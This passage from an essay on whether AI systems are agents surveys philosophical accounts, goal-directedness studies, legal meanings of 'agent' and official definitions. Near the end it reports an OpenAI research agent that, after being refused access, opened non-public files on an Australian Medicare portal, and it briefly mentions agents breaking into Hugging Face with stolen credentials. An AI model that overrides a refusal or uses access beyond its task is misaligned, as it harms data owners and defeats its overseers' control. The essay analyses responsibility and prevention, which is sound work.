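- its external environment.

An agent also develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try the stone on every hard object it finds.

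Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil tested this account on Coscientist, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 controls a web search, a documentation search, a code runner and laboratory equipment. When a user asked for a chemical reaction, the system looked up the conditions, calculated the quantities, learned how to operate a heater-shaker and ran the experiment. They still consider it more of a tool than an agent, because it can use only those four modules and its memory resets after each experiment, leaving it no accessible history.

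The residents of Smallville fit the model better. Their memories shape their plans, the results go back into their memories, and an invitation can give a resident a new goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that the residents fit the model inside the simulation, but doubt that the design would work in an open world, because even there the residents retrieved wrong memories and embellished facts. They conclude that no language model system of the time was fully an agent. A system with Coscientist's access to the world and a Smallville resident's memory would be a serious candidate, and they expected that one might exist by the time their paper appeared.

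The memory and tools that developers have added since then probably change the verdict. The persistent workspaces that Zhang and colleagues describe give newer systems a history they can access. Some systems can also extend their repertoire by writing and saving programs. Voyager, a system for playing Minecraft, did this in 2023 by storing programs that worked and reusing them to make more complicated items.

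New goals are the hardest part to establish. The coding system from the restaurant example might break the seating plan once, then write a test for the number of chairs, save a note explaining why, and run the test after every later change. Nobody would have asked it to keep that test passing, and the goal would have come from its own history. The goal is small and serves a larger one, but the same is true of cracking nuts. A system like this seems to meet the whole account. A text-only chatbot without memory across conversations doesn't, because whatever it has learned disappears when the conversation ends.

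Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could still object that people prescribe what such systems should learn, so their behaviour isn't authentic. But people also prescribe much of what children learn. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also suggest that made-up answers are a sign that current models aren't agents. This is a weak argument, because people also misremember and invent things and are still agents.

### Learning from results

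In his 2023 paper "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", the philosopher Patrick Butlin ties agency to learning from the results of one's outputs. On this view, a system does something to get a result only if past results of that kind are part of the reason it does so. A dog sits on command because sitting has brought it biscuits before. A stone reaches the ground whenever it falls, but reaching the ground has never made it more likely to fall.

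This condition separates two stages of a language model's training. Suppose a model answers customer complaints with either an apology or a refund form, and that 70% of the replies in its training text are apologies and 30% are refund forms. Training on prediction pushes the model towards those proportions, even if apologies never solve the customer's problem. If developers then use reinforcement learning to reward only replies that solve the problem, and only the refund form does, training pushes the form's probability from 30% towards 100% because it solves the problem.

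On this account, a model trained only to predict text isn't an agent. Models also trained on raters' scores, or on whether their code passes tests, have a better claim to be agents. Butlin thinks reinforcement learning systems can meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those which also use a model of their environment to search ahead come closer to acting for reasons. Having tools matters less here than the kind of training, because a text-only chatbot can learn from results, while a tool-using system can run on a model that never did.

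The "result" a language model learns from can also be only another model's score, which may have little to do with effects on anything outside the model. *Transforming Agency* describes a method in which people label steps of reasoning as right or wrong, developers train a second model on those labels, and the second model then rewards the language model for each good step. Rewarding the language model for passing a test is closer to what Butlin's idea requires, and rewarding it for solving a customer's problem is closer still.

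Another difficulty is that a model's weights normally stop changing before anyone uses it. Kenton and colleagues faced the same choice of whether to count the trained system or its training. It seems too strict to say that a dog stops being an agent once it has learned its last trick, but such a dog could still learn that sitting no longer brings biscuits. A chatbot can adjust in a similar way within a conversation when a user reports that its advice failed, and a system that saves the lesson in a file can keep it for longer.

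### Standing among people

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that all of these accounts focus on the wrong thing. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains meaning through the practice of giving and asking for reasons. If a friend says the shop is open, she commits herself to that claim. Others can ask how she knows, blame her if she is careless and trust her less next time.

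Fenoglio argues that when people talk to a language model, only the people do any of this. They decide whether the output is correct, answer for what follows from it, and determine whether it counts as a reason for anything. The model produces sentences that others can assess, but it doesn't commit itself to them. It lacks a position in a practice. No benchmark could detect such a position, so better models, memory and tools wouldn't provide one. He leaves open whether artificial systems could gain one through future institutions.

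Fenoglio's argument explains well why a chatbot's promise is worth less than a friend's, but it seems too narrow as an account of agency in general. A cat that pushes a glass off a table makes no commitments and can't give reasons, yet most philosophers who discuss animals would say that the cat acted. The same is true of a baby reaching for a toy. The argument is stronger if it concerns only the kind of agency that goes with being answerable to others.

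### Degrees instead of a threshold

In "Understanding Artificial Agency" (2024), Leonard Dung describes a system's agency with a profile rather than a single verdict. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and to what extent it acts for reasons. A text-only chatbot scores low on directly affecting the world because a person has to carry out most of what it suggests. The coding system scores higher on that and on planning, but it may score low on autonomy if it has to ask permission before every command.

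John Symons and Syed Abumusab also prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. In their 2024 paper, according to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, they argue that insisting on a threshold makes it harder to see how language models are already affecting social life.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that people treat agents and other things in categorically different ways. We rely on a machine, but we trust a person to understand why something is wrong. If a system has only some agent-like qualities, we should keep safeguards in place and check its work. People do sometimes need a yes-or-no answer, but agency could still be a matter of degree, just as growing up is gradual even though people need a legal age of adulthood.

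A profile can't show which of two systems is more of an agent when one plans better and the other has more autonomy, unless someone decides how much each dimension counts. This may not matter for most purposes, because a user who wants to know whether a system can safely run overnight can look at the relevant dimensions separately.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have begun to measure one of these dimensions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best can therefore score higher than a strong one that doesn't bother. Their formula is

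goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (capable − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "capable" is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by only 0.2 cm. The researchers tested how well a model could measure in a separate task. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which it measured that well and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

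With blocks of 6, 7 and 9 cm, for example, two blocks chosen at random have an average combined height of 14.67 cm. If the simulation gives 15.9 cm and the model's real towers average 15.5 cm (both figures are invented), the model's goal-directedness is (15.5 − 14.67) / (15.9 − 14.67), or about 0.68.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring.

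Every model measured each block less often when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Its towers were worse than they could have been. In another run, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed. Long contexts can't fully explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when they did the parts one after another in a single context than when they had to do the whole task at once.

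A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, aims that would compete with careful measuring. A high score doesn't establish agency either, since a thermostat that always does the little it can would presumably score 1. The formula measures how hard something works towards a goal, not whether it has beliefs, norms or anything at stake.

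Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. The figure was 100% in completely open grids and 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

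The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

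The researchers trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal state. These networks identified the contents of a square with roughly 70% accuracy, and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model made many of its mistakes because it represented the grid inaccurately, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal, although with only four possible moves some of these matches would happen by chance. The model's moves were also right slightly more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed one (82.5%), so the reconstruction didn't perfectly capture whatever guided them.

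The researchers could also partly predict the model's moves from its internal state. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, they could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, they predicted the next move more accurately (66%, up from 41.5%) but long sequences less accurately. The internal state seems to have held a rough plan at first, and then mainly the next step.

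If the map and plan guide behaviour, the model has something close to the beliefs and intentions of the standard account. Arghal and colleagues haven't established that the map and plan guide behaviour. Altering the internal state at a single layer, in the places where the researchers had read the map, didn't change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, either at the text of the map or just before the model's answer. The Othello experiments gave stronger evidence, because altering that network's internal representation of the board did change its moves.

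The table applies the accounts to three kinds of system. It assumes that the systems with tools can act over many steps, and that the one with lasting memory can also write and save new tools. Several verdicts are inferences, because philosophers have mostly discussed particular systems rather than these categories.

| What the account requires | Text-only chatbot | Tools, no lasting memory | Tools and lasting memory |
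|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving and acting (Russell and Norvig) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires that cause behaviour | Doubtful, because its desires may not be stable | Arguably, during a task | Yes, on most theories of belief and desire |
| Individuality, asymmetry and norms of its own | No | No, though it leads more of the interaction | No, though it leads more of the interaction |
| History, repertoire and environment that shape each other | No | No | Arguably yes |
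| Learning from the results of its outputs | In training, if developers used reinforcement | In training, if developers used reinforcement | The same, and through saved lessons |
| A position in human practices of giving reasons | No | No | No |
| A profile of degrees | Low on direct effects | Higher on direct effects and planning | Higher again on long-term planning |

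## What follows for responsibility and law?

Russell and Norvig's definition does not settle who is responsible for what an agent does. It covers vacuum cleaners and even pocket calculators, which nobody holds responsible for their actions. The word "agent" has other meanings in philosophy and law, and people arguing about an AI system can switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

### Three meanings of "agent"

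In the textbook, an agent perceives and acts. In philosophy, an agent does things in its own right, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. If a bakery's manager orders flour for the bakery, the owner has to pay for it. The owner may have to pay even if she privately told the manager not to order any, provided she led the supplier to believe the manager was allowed to.

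The manager is an agent in all three senses, which makes it easy to assume that they go together. Suppose a user asks a system with web tools to buy a birthday cake for at most £40, and it orders one for £400. Someone might argue:

1. The system is an agent.
2. Agents are responsible for what they do.
3. So the system is responsible for overspending by £360.

One argument for holding language models responsible is that they are agents, and agents are responsible for what they do. The first premise is true in the textbook's sense of "agent". The second is plausible only in the philosopher's sense. Even then it is too strong, because most philosophers would call a cat an agent without holding it responsible for breaking a glass. In the textbook's sense the second premise is false, since a thermostat is an agent but isn't responsible for what it does.

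In common law, agency is a relationship that both sides agree to, and a program can't legally agree to anything. So it is a similar mistake to argue that the user has to pay for what the system orders because the system is her agent and she is its principal. She may well have to pay, but for a different reason. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the user ordered the cake herself, with a tool that worked badly. Whether she can return it, or recover the money from the company that supplied the system, depends on the contracts, consumer law and who was careless.

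American lawyers have added to the confusion with the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, uses the term for a program that can start or respond to a transaction without human review. Two such programs can form a contract between the people who use them. This meaning is much closer to the textbook's than to the common law's.

A company could also use the word "agent" to avoid responsibility, by arguing that its system acted autonomously and the company did not. A California law, AB 316, bars this defence, so a court can reject it without deciding how autonomous the system was. According to *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, the law applies in civil cases to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant can still argue that the system didn't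 cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

### Can something without a mind be a moral agent?

In their 2004 paper "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an artificial system can be a moral agent. They set three conditions for being an agent: interactivity (the system and its environment can act on each other), autonomy (the system can change its state without an outside trigger) and adaptability (the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state).

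Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A chatbot, for example, adapts at the level of a conversation but not at the level of its weights.

Floridi and Sanders call an agent a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. In one of their examples, a search-and-rescue dog does good by finding a missing person, but it isn't morally responsible for the rescue because, to the dog, the search is a game. They call the source of a good or bad action "accountable", and call it "responsible" only if it deserves praise or blame. If a program does harm, people can hold it accountable by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

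Floridi applied the idea to recent systems in his 2025 article "AI as Agency Without Intelligence". He argues that agency comes in several forms, and that AI is a new form that doesn't require intelligence.

Other philosophers think agency itself requires more. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil cite a 2021 paper by Swanepoel, who defines agents as entities that can do things with intent, and holds that intent requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. They object that this definition excludes most animals. That is a good objection to an account of agency, but it is weaker against the claim that responsibility requires intent, because people rarely hold animals responsible.

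In "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems matter morally because designers and users build their intentions into them, but that the systems have no intentions of their own. It is also hard to make sense of blaming a system that lacks understanding. It can't regret opening someone's private files if it doesn't understand why that is wrong, and a fine would cost it nothing.

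Even a system with beliefs and desires might not be responsible for what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents already have both. Small children certainly do, but we hold them responsible for very little, because they don't yet understand enough about what they are doing or why it matters.

Floridi and Sanders don't blame software either, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether to call something a moral agent if it can do harm but doesn't deserve blame. Using the term makes it easier to evaluate and correct a system without first working out whose intention lay behind each action, but it also makes it easier for a company to suggest that its product is at fault. Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility addresses that worry only for people who keep the two apart, and in everyday English the words are nearly synonyms.

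People already take precautions against things they don't blame. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe a cat that likes to push things off tables, and its owners learn to stop leaving mugs there. If the cat later breaks a guest's mug, the guest can reasonably complain to the owners, who knew what the cat was likely to do.

### The textbook's influence on official definitions

Governments have borrowed a lot from Russell and Norvig's account of an agent, usually without using the word "agent". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for AI in 2019. An accompanying paper by its experts, *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, described an AI system as "sensors, operational logic and actuators". The sensors collect data from the environment, and the actuators change its state. The paper based this description on the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, and many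 later definitions in laws and standards trace back to the textbook or the paper.

The OECD's formal 2019 definition left out the sensors and actuators but kept the rest. It described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for human-defined objectives. Member countries approved a revised version in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) then published an explanatory memorandum. An article on the revision, credited to Stuart Russell, points out that governments need a definition of AI to regulate it.

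The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses nearly the same words in Article 3(1). The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) does define an "AI agent" as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". The table lists the key words beside the textbook's terms.

| Russell and Norvig | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023, and EU AI Act | ISO/IEC "AI agent" |
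|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts | Not in the definition itself | "the input it receives" | "senses" |
| Actions | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | The same, plus "content" | "takes actions" |
| Environment | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "its environment" |
| Performance measure (for judging an agent) | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "its goals" |

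The 2023 revision fits language models better in two ways. "Content" covers text, images and other material that is neither a prediction nor a decision. "Implicit objectives" covers aims that nobody wrote down, such as those a system acquires from its training data.

A text-only chatbot counts as an AI system under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, because it receives input and generates content that can influence a virtual environment. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, virtual environments include digital spaces, data flows and software. Article 50 confirms that chatbots are covered, since it requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, a duty aimed largely at chatbots.

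The Act's definition is also narrower than the textbook's in that an AI system has to infer "how to generate outputs", and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The three-line vacuum cleaner is therefore an agent for Russell and Norvig but not an AI system under the Act. A thermostat might even meet the ISO definition of an AI agent if its designer's goal counts as "its" goal. Franklin and Graesser had the same problem with agendas.

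More recent official descriptions of AI agents are closer to the way builders use the word. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which independent experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that can make plans, carry out tasks in several steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing "AI agent systems", which it described as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. This description includes both the model and its scaffolding, much as Russell and Norvig's formula does.

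A text-only chatbot can be an agent under the textbook's definition and an AI system under European law, but it would not be an AI agent under the American description, and probably not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s. Bent worried about this kind of confusion, although it does little harm as long as each document is clear about what it covers.

None of these definitions assigns responsibility to the system. The AI Act uses its definition to identify what it regulates and imposes duties on "providers" and "deployers", who are people, companies and public bodies.

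### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra). OpenAI later said that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

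OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September.

Albanese described the agent almost as if it were a stubborn person. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that the portal had refused it access to some information, but it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer, if you like". A later release from his office, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), called it "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated government websites".

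OpenAI also described its models as having acted. It first said that "our models took actions we did not intend". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). By saying "our", OpenAI accepted a connection to what happened, but "did not intend" refers to the company's own state of mind, so neither phrase requires the models to have had intentions.

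So officials and the company agreed that the agent or model had acted, which is true in the textbook's sense. The system received information about medical spending and about what the portal blocked it from getting, and it responded by doing something else. A philosopher can still ask whether it acted in its own right, but Albanese's "if you like" suggests that he was not trying to answer that question.

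Nobody expected the agent to answer for the incident. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear at the inquiry, so Kwon went instead and apologised. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "should have handled our responsibilities better" and had learnt to inform people even when it had only partial information. Much of the criticism concerned the delay in telling the government. The agent could hardly have been responsible for that on any theory, because people at OpenAI decided when to tell the government and which address to use. Albanese also promised to investigate why the government's own systems had not detected the access.

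OpenAI had faced no criminal case by November. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), a lawyer explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and can't hold intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company was at fault.

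Prosecution would be difficult if the offence requires intent. If an employee had opened the same files on purpose, knowing he had no permission, a prosecutor could use his messages and testimony to prove what he knew. An agent's access may have been deliberate in Albanese's loose sense, but the people who ran the agent can truthfully deny having wanted it to open the files. The *Los Angeles Times* article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that some American legal experts see the same obstacle to prosecuting AI companies over other break-ins by their agents.

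A court can avoid the problem by looking at what people knew and failed to do. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compares the situation to owning a tiger and leaving the cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew it could. Nelson isn't sure that AI models are quite like tigers, but he thinks the comparison is "probably a decent framework".

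Australia's government seems to be moving in this direction. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the offence would apply when a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Under this wording, the model acts but the company is at fault, so a prosecutor would not have to prove anything about the model's mind. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

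The review also recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, so the details may change.

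### Listing what a system can learn and change

A court can't use the textbook's definition to decide who was at fault in the Medicare case, but it is useful for working out, before anyone switches a system on, what its sensors let it learn and what its actuators let it change. People can agree on the answers even if they disagree completely about whether the system has a mind.

Suppose a company wants a system to answer questions about medical spending. It could build it in at least three ways:

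| Design | What the system can learn | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | What the user types | What the user believes and does |
| Chatbot that searches a stored collection of public reports | What the user types, and what is in the reports | What the user believes and does |
| System with open access to the internet | Whatever outside computers send back | The user's beliefs, and anything outside computers let it change |

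On the internet, even a request to read a page is an action on someone else's computer, though a manager might describe the research all three do as "just reading". If its internet connection is secure enough to block everything else, a system with the second design can't open files on a Medicare portal, however persistent it is. It might also give worse answers, because the stored reports could be out of date.

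The list also helps identify who made the relevant choices. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, points out in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent can act on its own only with what people have given it, including its tools, login details and task. People at a company decide whether to connect a system to the internet and whether to monitor what it sends. If Australia creates the "failure to prevent" offence, a court could ask whether the company had made such a list and what it did about the risks on it.

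The list has to cover everything the channels allow, not only what the instructions ask for. OpenAI's models went beyond their directions, so a list based on those directions would have missed the non-public files. Even a careful list can become outdated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used stolen credentials, which gave them access nobody had meant them to have. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" after one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.

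A list of channels also does not show how likely a system is to misuse them. Two models with the same internet access may behave very differently when a website blocks a request, and a company can find out how they behave only by testing them.
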